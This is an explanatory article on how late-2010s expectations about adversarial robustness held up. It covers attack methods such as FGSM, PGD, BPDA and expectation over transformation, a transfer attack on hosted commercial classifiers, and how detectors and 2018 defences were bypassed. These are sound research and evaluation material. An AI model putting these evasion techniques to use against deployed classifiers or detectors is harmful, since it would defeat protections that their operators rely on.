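# How well did late-2010s expectations about adversarial robustness research hold up?

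## What is an adversarial example, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen to cause a machine learning model to make a mistake. The best-known kind is a photograph with a faint pattern of noise added. A person can't see the change, but a model that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy, often with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard demonstration, in which a leading image network of the time labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon after such a pattern was added.

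Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers on inputs like these. It became one of the busiest topics in machine learning, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) put the literature at more than 3,000 papers. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers made many predictions about where the work would lead, and much of the evidence for and against them comes as percentages. These percentages mean little unless the reader knows what the attacker could do and how hard the testers tried to make the model fail.

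Most of the research concerns image classifiers. To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The field's main test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A classifier is a function that takes those numbers and returns ten scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. In training, developers adjust the function's internal parameters (its weights) to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is large when the correct class scores badly. An attacker leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss.

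Two groups discovered adversarial examples at about the same time. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, who wrote *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; posted online in 2017), came from computer security, where spammers and malware authors had been evading filters for years. They took malicious PDF files that a classifier had caught and changed them step by step in the direction that most reduced its "malicious" score, staying within a maximum distance of the original. The modified files got past small neural networks as well as support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier at the time.

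Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in the deep networks that had just begun to do very well at image recognition, and their paper introduced the term "adversarial examples". For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r)=l,$$

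with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. They succeeded on every network and every image they tried. Sheer noise did far less damage. When they buried handwritten digits under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size took accuracy to 0%. Some of these images also fooled networks that had played no part in making them: examples built against one small network made a second network of a different width fail 20.3% of the time.

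The term's meaning has shifted since the 2013 paper. Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write that paper, noted in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the field had no agreed definition, and he argued that the change need not be small. He counted as adversarial a phone photo he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which he picked because it confused a vision model. Most papers still stick to small changes, largely for convenience. A slightly altered picture keeps its known label, so a computer can do the scoring, whereas if attackers may submit any picture, a person has to look at each one and decide what it shows.

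### What the attacker may do

Ordinary testing assumes that nobody is trying to make the model fail. Robustness testing needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

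An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer (a "targeted" attack). Someone trying to get through a face-recognition door, for example, needs the system to mistake them for a person with access, so a random misidentification would not help.

Capability usually means a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$: the largest change the attacker may make under a stated rule of measurement. Two rules dominate. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the individual pixel values, then

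$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value in the image, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. On CIFAR-10, the customary budgets are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. Digital images normally store each value as one of 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the full range.

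The two budgets allow different kinds of change. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 makes a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget. An attacker with an L2 budget can instead change a handful of pixels a great deal. Goodfellow preferred L-infinity for this reason, and gave an example using handwritten digits. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which leaves a 4 looking like a 4, has an L2 length of 4.8, while he found a 4 and a 9 in the same data set that were only 2.83 apart. The harmless noise is therefore a bigger change than the difference between those two digits when measured by L2, but correctly a smaller one when measured by L-infinity.

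These budgets don't describe real attackers, who have no reason to limit how much they change pixels. Goodfellow called the exercise a toy game, useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical purposes. Carlini and colleagues gave it a narrower defense. They argued that a model robust to small pixel changes may still fail against realistic attacks, but that a model that isn't robust to small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticizes the budgets for a different reason, arguing that attacks at 8/255 alter images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them.

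The last thing to specify is how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker has less, anywhere from no access at all to unlimited queries that return full scores. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works, because designs leak and only something like a key can stay secret. Attacks can also succeed without access to the weights. The attacker can query a model, train a substitute on its answers, attack the substitute, and then try the results on the original. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With 800 queries, they reached misclassification rates of 96.19% on Amazon's classifier and 88.94% on Google's.

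### How gradient attacks work

Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The attacker wants a $\delta$ within budget that makes $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ as large as possible. The tool for this is the gradient $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, a list with one entry per pixel value giving how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The same software that trains a network computes it cheaply. For small changes the loss is close to a straight-line function of the image:

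$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Under an L-infinity budget each $\delta_i$ can be anything between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, independently of the others, so the best choice is to push every value the full distance in the direction that helps. This gives the one-step attack of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

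A linear model shows why this is so effective. Take a score that is just a weighted sum of the 3,072 inputs, where every weight has size 0.01 and some are positive and some negative. The attacker changes each input by 8/255 and matches the sign of the change to the sign of the weight. Every input then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 .$$

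Now keep the changes the same size but pick their signs at random. Most of the pushes cancel. The average shift is zero, and one standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017 .$$

The ratio between the score change an attacker can cause and the typical change from random noise of the same size is the square root of the number of inputs, here about 55. Suppose the model answers "cat" whenever the score is above zero, and some cat picture scores 0.5. The attacker easily flips the answer by reversing all the signs of the perturbation. Random noise would need a fluctuation of nearly 29 standard deviations to do the same, which will effectively never happen. The ratio grows with resolution, reaching about 388 for a colour image 224 pixels square.

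So a model can withstand noise and still be vulnerable to an attacker. The arithmetic above shows that having many inputs is enough to cause this, without any unusual property of neural networks, but not that it fully explains the vulnerability of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues went further and argued that real networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear models. That claim is less certain, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along different directions and found them markedly less linear along the attack direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the explanation assumes.

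Because real networks curve, one big step based on the slope at the starting point often misses. The remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

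Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which brings the image back within budget whenever a step takes it outside. For L-infinity, the projection clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original and to the range 0 to 1. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may run the procedure several times. Biggio and colleagues had already used the same step-and-project routine on their PDF files.

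### Why a robustness score is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack within a given budget. The quantity everybody would like to know is stricter than that, because it covers every change the budget permits:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\big\{\, i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \,\big\}.$$

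Here $n$ is the number of test images and # counts those that pass. No one can try every $\delta$, and computing the figure exactly is NP-hard (roughly, the worst-case computing time grows very rapidly with the size of the problem) even for networks with a single layer. Testers run an attack instead. If the attack succeeds on an image, it has found an adversarial example, so the image is not robust. If it fails, the image may be safe or the attack may have been too weak, but testers count the image as robust either way. The measured figure can therefore be too high but never too low, and a better attack can only lower it.

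Mądry and colleagues' results show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. They used adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images generated afresh as training goes on. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps. All three attacks had the same budget of 8/255.

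The error can be much larger when a defence interferes with the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, with a gap of more than ten percentage points for 13. The figure for Mądry and colleagues' model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but another CIFAR-10 defence fell from 31.4% to zero. A version of PGD that used the ordinary training loss had left that second model's accuracy at 89.48%, and switching to a differently scaled loss reduced it to zero. One known cause of such gaps is that when a model assigns almost all its probability to the right answer, the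 gradient of the ordinary loss rounds to zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. This is a form of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist.

Only a proof can give a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy. Certified defences provide this by guaranteeing, for a particular image, that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. The proven accuracy is usually well below the accuracy measured under attack, but occasionally the two are close. In Croce and Hein's tests, one model for handwritten digits had a proven robust accuracy of 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Its true robust accuracy on that test set lies between those two figures.

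RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes some designs that tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust, such as models that make random choices while classifying. Croce and colleagues also invited outsiders to test the admitted models with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and gave the leaderboard a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any attack had produced.

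## What did researchers expect between 2017 and 2019?

In February 2017, Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and four colleagues described adversarial examples as "a concrete problem in AI safety that can be addressed in the short term". They were writing in a blog post for the AI laboratory OpenAI, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), and said in the same sentence that a fix would take a serious research effort. They set no date, and "addressed" is a weaker claim than "solved".

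The rest of the post is less hopeful. They thought only two methods had so far provided a significant defence. One was adversarial training, which at the time usually meant training on one-step attacks, which take little computation. The other was defensive distillation, in which a network learns from the probabilities that an earlier network gave to each class, instead of from plain labels. An attacker with more computing power could break both. They wrote that every strategy they had tested blocked one kind of attack but left an opening for an attacker who knew about the defence. So they were optimistic about the problem as a research topic, but didn't think anyone had a defence that worked.

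### Would anyone find a working defence?

In the same month, Goodfellow and Papernot asked in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* whether anyone should expect a complete defence. They gave two reasons why defending is hard. First, an adversarial example is the solution to an optimization problem that researchers have no good theory for, so it is very hard to argue that a defence rules out every solution. Second, a defended model has to behave well on every possible input, while ordinary models receive only a tiny fraction of them.

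Neither reason rules out a successful defence, and Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that "no one yet knows whether defending against adversarial examples is a theoretically hopeless endeavor". They compared machine learning with other contests between attackers and defenders, but couldn't say which it would resemble. In cryptography, the defender seems to have the advantage, because a correctly implemented cipher reliably keeps a message secret. In war, the attacker seems to have it, because building a nuclear bomb is much easier than building a city that can withstand one.

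Others saw the gap between attacks and defenses closing. In her conference report *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna wrote that attacks were still ahead but that "the defense side is starting to catch up" (Krakovna, 2017). This was her overall impression, based on some new methods for detecting adversarial examples and the news that adversarial training now worked on larger models and data sets.

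In December, Goodfellow (2017) presented thermometer encoding, a defence from his own group, in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*. It replaces each pixel value with a row of on-off digits so that the network no longer responds almost linearly to small changes. His slides report "large improvements" against white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and note that the accuracy under attack would have been a record on clean images six years earlier. They also list the drawbacks: slightly lower clean accuracy, only a small gain against attacks transferred from other models, and results on a harder data set that he labelled "still very broken".

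The boldest claim came from Mądry and colleagues, who had just made PGD the standard attack to train and test against. They wrote in their introduction that their findings suggest "secure neural networks are within reach". They were more cautious in their conclusion, writing that the findings "give us hope" that robust models "may be within current reach".

In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017), Madry and colleagues started projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points on each of several images and found that nearly all the runs ended at about the same loss, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that PGD was roughly as strong as any gradient-based attack could be, so a network that withstood PGD would withstand the others too. They granted that a few much worse points might exist where PGD would not find them. Under their strongest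 attacks, their network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%. They called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" but believed that larger networks and more work in the same direction would produce a robust one. They published the code and invited everyone to attack both networks.

In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow said he had hoped that "something simple (Bayesian deep nets?)" would solve the problem and also hold up on inputs that nobody had a way to score. (Bayesian networks keep track of their own uncertainty.) He called the outcome disappointing. The best results came from training directly on the quantity the tester would later measure, and these defences didn't carry over to changes outside the budget.

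Because of that disappointment, he wanted researchers to look for indirect methods, which make a model harder to fool without training it on a particular attack. One example was label smoothing, where developers train a network to be slightly less than certain of the right answer. He also asked for work on attack models other than small pixel changes, on "messy real problems", and outside vision. A year later, Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, proposed dynamic models, which keep changing so that an attacker can't find one mistake and keep exploiting it. The article reports no results, only his thoughts on where the field should go. He also gave an invited talk on the same theme, *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples* (2019), at a workshop on safe machine learning.

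### Would proofs settle the matter?

In June 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot argued in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that the field needed verification, because testing can show that a model fails but never that it is safe. They used "verification" to mean a compelling argument that a system will not misbehave across a very broad range of circumstances. They thought such guarantees would be central to machine learning's future wherever attackers are present, and would "almost certainly be grounded in formal verification". They also hoped for better defences "in the near future", and reasoned that once models stopped failing so easily, testing might no longer expose the remaining flaws.

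They acknowledged how little verification could do. The first system of this kind had handled networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. A later one could handle full-sized image classifiers, but only by assuming that some units didn't matter for a given input, and an attacker could exploit those units. Even a perfect verifier would check only images very close to a known one, and nobody can list in advance all the images a system will encounter. They suggested that if complete verification proved too hard, researchers could borrow partial methods from other areas of computer security, such as fuzzing, in which engineers run a program on many strange inputs to see what breaks.

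The idea reached a wider audience in July 2018 through a magazine for computing professionals. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) recommended more verification tools "to end the arms race between attackers and defenders", and said that these "could help defenders eventually gain a fundamental advantage". They did not predict a winner, and closed by asking whether attackers would stay ahead indefinitely, the two sides would keep overtaking each other, or defenders would gain a permanent lead.

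Their pessimism came from the number of possible inputs. A list of only 300 on-off values has more possible settings than there are atoms in the universe, and they thought it highly improbable that a learned model would handle every input acceptably. They blamed the adversarial examples of the time on networks behaving too linearly, but warned that fixing this might only introduce some "equally vexing category of vulnerabilities". They were also hopeful, because attackers might find it impractical to search for reliable mistakes in a more robust model, especially without access to its weights. The field could learn how the arms race between attackers and defenders would turn out by continuing it to the end, or by proving that it must eventually settle.

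Researchers who built the first certified defences had the same ambition. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang opened *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) by observing that new attacks kept defeating new defences, and asked whether anyone could end the race. Their method covered only networks with a single hidden layer, and assumed an attacker who could change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. A few months later, Goodfellow pointed out that every existing certificate also assumed a limited attacker of this kind. Such a certificate does not guarantee protection against an attacker who alters the image in another way.

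### The doubters

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, then both at Berkeley, doubted the defences and argued mainly by breaking them. Their 2016 paper *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* dealt with one of the two methods OpenAI would soon list as significant. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), they bypassed ten methods for spotting altered inputs. They concluded that detection was much harder than people had believed and that researchers needed to test their proposals better, but they didn't claim that defence was impossible.

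In his 2019 keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini assessed the field as a whole. He went through defences published at leading conferences since 2016 and marked one after another as "broken". He noted that image generation had gone from crude pictures to convincing ones in three years, while six years of work on adversarial examples looked much less impressive. "Have we even made any progress?" he asked on one slide. But he was more optimistic about some defences. In a second talk that year, *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, he included a method that classifies images through a randomized mechanism under the heading "Defenses I do believe will be effective".

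David Evans, a computer security professor at the University of Virginia who spoke at the same San Francisco workshop as Goodfellow, thought the field might be working on the wrong question. *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018) makes three objections to defining an adversarial example by its closeness to some original. He argued that any model that draws boundaries between classes will have such examples, that the definition puts a "very unnatural limit on adversary strength", and that it counts every successful attack as equally valuable to the attacker.

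Evans's own work on malware required only that a file evading a detector still do its damage when opened, even if it did not resemble the original. His group evolved variants of 500 malicious PDF files, checked each variant by running it in a real PDF reader on an isolated machine, and found a single insertion that worked on 162 of the 500. He also counted 675 papers on adversarial examples by 22 May 2018 and projected about 1,240 for the full year. He brought up alchemy, which had a testable goal, an established theory and methodical experiments, and was "wrong and ultimately unsuccessful, but led to modern chemistry".

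In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made the related complaint that most defence papers studied abstract games with no link to a specific security concern. They asked researchers to say which real attacker they had in mind. Goodfellow was a co-author, so the criticism came partly from inside the field.

In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot had also raised the possibility, on mathematical grounds, that "no machine learning model will ever be fully robust and accurate". They had in mind the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all learning algorithms do equally well on new data when averaged over every possible data set. The theorem doesn't apply to adversarial examples as it stands, because the average includes data sets in which a tiny change to an image changes the right answer. Research on adversarial examples assumes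 that it doesn't. It was an open question whether some version of the theorem would hold under that assumption. If one did, attackers might have a permanent advantage.

By the following year researchers had proved theorems of this sort. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved that for certain classes of problems no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. The limit depends on how the data is spread out and how much the attacker may change. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a simple task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. The "may" in the title is deliberate, since a constructed task doesn't settle what happens with photographs. Mądry, a co-author, had written a year earlier that secure networks were within reach. The two positions are compatible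 if networks can be made secure at some loss of accuracy.

The strongest defences tended to lower accuracy on clean inputs, so whether one is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. Goodfellow compared an ordinary classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with the leading defended model of the time. He estimated that the defended model made fewer mistakes overall only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. He warned that the true figure was uncertain, because a better attack could lower either model's accuracy.

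### What else might the work be good for?

The standard example of danger was a self-driving car misreading a stop sign. In 2017 OpenAI described an attacker who uses stickers or paint to make a car take a stop sign for a yield sign, and said that adversarial examples "have the potential to be dangerous". Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot used the same scenario, but on the condition that the car lacked other safeguards, such as a map of known stop signs. Most papers instead studied tiny changes to an image's pixels, which Goodfellow described in his lecture as "not a current, applied security problem". Many of these papers still opened with the stop sign, so a reader could easily confuse the two threats.

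Some researchers hoped that a model without adversarial examples would see more as people do. Goodfellow ended his lecture with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. He thought classifiers, too, were often right for the wrong reasons, and that studying their failures could help researchers build algorithms that "actually understand the tasks we assign them to do". He said this research might also lead to better ordinary classifiers and insight into the human brain.

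Tsipras and colleagues added some evidence in 2018, reporting that the features robust models learn tend to line up better with human perception. In May 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation for why adversarial examples exist. As Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) summarize it, the examples come from "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the right answer but that people can't perceive. On this account, a classifier fooled by such a pattern is applying something true it learned from the data, and a model trained to ignore these patterns would have to rely more on what people can see.

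Research on adversarial examples was linked to AI safety from the start. OpenAI wrote that adversarial examples "give us some traction on AI safety". Safety researchers worried mostly about future systems, much more intelligent than people, that might not behave as their designers intended. Nobody could run experiments on such systems in 2017, but adversarial examples showed that simple, existing algorithms already behaved in unintended ways, which gave researchers a version of the problem they could study. OpenAI claimed only "some traction", and its post also mentioned the need to explore many other aspects of machine learning security. The post didn't discuss whether methods or habits learned on image classifiers would carry over to more intelligent systems.

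### Would better models simply stop being fooled?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says the safety community had often assumed that robustness was a problem that "will be solved naturally" as systems became more capable and general. FAR.AI was describing this belief in retrospect and arguing against it. Direct statements of the belief from 2017 to 2019 are harder to find, and the closest ones are narrower.

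Some researchers linked robustness to network size. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks were somewhat more robust to one-step attacks even without adversarial training, and put this under the heading "capacity alone helps". Larger networks still needed adversarial training to resist strong attacks. In a report on adversarial training, Krakovna also mentioned that higher-capacity models resisted attacks better. Network size is not the same as general ability. Goodfellow came closer to the broader belief about ability when he recalled that, until recently, security and ordinary progress had "seemed fully aligned: just make the model better". By 2018 he thought security research needed some goals of its own.

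AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed safety researchers in the summer of 2019, and two of them touched on the question. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, predicted that more powerful systems would be easier to understand because they would use features that people also use. A system with a narrow job can rely on odd cues that fail everywhere else, and he expected broader training to favour concepts such as objects and causes. He called this point "a lot sketchier" than his first, that gradual progress would leave time to correct mistakes, and said it was partly raw intuition. He didn't mention adversarial examples, but his prediction, combined with the idea of non-robust features, would have given a reason to expect capable models to become harder to fool.

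Adam Gleave, another Berkeley student, was less reassured by progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he said that the best game-playing systems of the time, though superhuman in their narrow domains, were "very much lacking in robustness", and that researchers seemed almost obsessed with flashy results. He thought better techniques might make some safety problems easier, but gave this only 5% of the weight in his reasons for optimism. In *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*, a lecture from 2019 or later, Mądry asked whether "just" scaling up was all the field needed, and offered adversarial examples as a sign that models deviate from human perception in unexpected ways.

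### Eight expectations to test

The table below summarizes these views as eight expectations. To be included, an expectation had to be specific enough for later results to support or contradict it, and it had to matter to how people spent their effort. Seven have a source from 2017 to 2019. The eighth, about capability, relies on the 2023 description. The table includes it because, if true, it would have made much of the other work unnecessary.

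Anyone drawing up such a list in 2026 knows how things turned out, which makes it easy to pick claims that now look foolish or prophetic and pass over the dull ones. It is just as easy to drop a hedge. Without "could" and "eventually", "could help defenders eventually gain" an advantage becomes a promise that they will win. The sample also leans heavily on Goodfellow, who wrote or co-wrote many of the statements on both sides, and on people who wrote blog posts and gave keynotes, who may well have been more confident than the hundreds of others publishing at the time. Nobody quoted here held all eight expectations, some of which are in tension, and hardly anyone gave a date or probability. The table therefore lists each claim with a hedge or objection from the time, where there was one.

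| Expectation | How someone put it | Hedge or objection at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research would soon yield working defences | OpenAI, 2017: "can be addressed in the short term" | It would take "a serious research effort" |
| Adversarial training would scale to reliable robustness | Mądry and colleagues, 2017: "secure neural networks are within reach" | CIFAR-10 results were "still far from satisfactory" |
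| Robustness is impossible, or costs accuracy | Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017: perhaps no model "will ever be fully robust and accurate" | They raised it as a possibility; the 2018 theorems cover particular kinds of problem |
| Proofs would end the cycle of attack and defence | Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018: verification tools "to end the arms race" | "Could" and "eventually"; each certificate covers only one kind of change |
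| Robust models would see as people do | Goodfellow, 2018: algorithms that "actually understand the tasks" | Studying adversarial examples "can help" |
| Capability would bring robustness | *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, 2023: many assumed it "will be solved naturally" | A later description, by critics of the belief; in 2019 Gleave gave a similar idea little weight |
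| Small perturbations threatened deployed systems | OpenAI, 2017: they "have the potential to be dangerous" | Goodfellow, 2018: tiny pixel changes are "not a current, applied security problem" |
| The work was good practice for AI safety | OpenAI, 2017: "some traction on AI safety" | "Some"; safe AI would need work on many other aspects of security |

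## Why did most proposed defences break?

OpenAI's researchers hoped in 2017 that the field could deal with adversarial examples in the short term. New defences did appear quickly, but most of those that outsiders tested were far weaker than reported. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective. Typically, researchers had concluded that their model was robust because the attack they tried had failed, but a better attack then found adversarial examples.

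### How gradient masking works

Gradient attacks fail if slight changes to an image reveal nothing about larger ones.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives the image. A pixel at 0.43 becomes 0.4, and it still does if the attacker raises it by 0.001, so the loss doesn't change. The same is true of practically every other pixel, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by about 0.031, and a pixel raised from 0.43 to 0.461 rounds to 0.5. That changes the classifier's input by 0.1, more than three times the budget. About 63% of possible pixel values are close enough to a rounding threshold for this to work. The rounding therefore stops PGD from finding the adversarial examples but doesn't remove them.

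*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three ways a defence's design can cause this problem and showed how to get around each.

Rounding is an example of what they called shattered gradients, where some step in the defence has no gradient or a misleading one. Call the preprocessing step $g$ and the classifier $f$. The purpose of $g$ is to clean up the image without changing what it shows, so its output is close to its input. The attacker can therefore run the real defence to get its answer, but pretend when computing the gradient that $g$ did nothing:

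$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\,\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\,\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. If $g$ changes the image too much for this to work, the attacker can substitute any smooth function that behaves similarly. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker must still use $g$ itself in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function there too, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely.

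Other defences make random choices, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next. The attacker's remedy is to average over many choices, which is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. If $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are random draws of the transformation, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

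For one randomized defence, ten draws per step were enough.

The last kind of defence repairs the image with a long computation, such as running another network repeatedly. The gradient through this computation is a product of many factors, so it can be too small or too large to help the attacker choose a step. For example, fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to less than $10^{-15}$, while fifty factors of 1.5 multiply to more than 600 million. BPDA sometimes works here as well. The attacker can also search only among images that the repair step $g$ would leave unchanged, by writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is a smooth function chosen so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and searching over $z$ without the repair step.

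Gradient masking can be accidental, so Athalye and colleagues listed symptoms that defenders can check for. A one-step attack shouldn't beat a many-step attack, and an attacker without the model's weights shouldn't do better than one who has them. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Allowing larger changes to the image should make the attack more successful, and with no limit it should always succeed, since the attacker can then replace the image altogether. If a defence fails any of these checks, the attack used to test it is broken, so the test doesn't show whether the model is robust.

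### The detectors of 2017

When Krakovna wrote in 2017 that defenders were starting to catch up, she was thinking partly of new detectors, which flag altered images instead of trying to classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors from seven papers, two of which came from the conference she was reporting on. They tried each detector against an attacker who didn't know it existed and one who knew everything about it. Where the results called for it, they also tried an attacker who knew only the detector's type.

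Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their authors believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors got past all ten. Carlini and Wagner did this by writing a new loss function for each detector, so that the attack searched for images that fooled the classifier and also passed the detector's check.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" measured detectors by how much more the attacker had to change the image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fooling an unprotected network took an average L2 change of 2.05. Adding a detector trained on adversarial examples raised this to only 2.26. Another detector, which used the network's internal activity to score how typical an image was of its class, raised it to 3.81, where people start to notice the change. The same method failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the time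 the adversarial image scored as *more* typical than the original.

The best of the ten detectors ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images whose answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, with 60% of the altered images still detected. Many researchers would have stopped there and reported a successful defence. Carlini and Wagner found that their loss function was badly scaled, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. The required change on CIFAR-10 was about five times larger than before, but still invisible. They called the detector the only one of the ten that wasn't completely broken, and named randomness as the most promising direction for future work.

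Combining weak detectors didn't help much either. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked several combined defences and found them not significantly harder to beat than their individual parts.

### The 2018 conference defences

Athalye and colleagues next examined the nine papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that reported robustness against a white-box attacker without proving it. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, each within the budget used in the original paper.

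One of the six was thermometer encoding, the defence from Goodfellow's group that he had presented a few months earlier. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the digits 1111110000. These digits jump from 0 to 1, so the encoding shattered the gradient. The original results contained a warning sign. A model that combined the encoding with adversarial training scored 80% against the white-box attack but only 67% against images made for a different model, although the white-box attacker should have had the advantage. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding did better, because the model with the encoding had trained against a weak attack and so had never learned to resist a strong one.

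| Defence at ICLR 2018 | Accuracy its authors reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | over 60% for the best versions | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (repairs the image with a generative model) | 46% | 9% |
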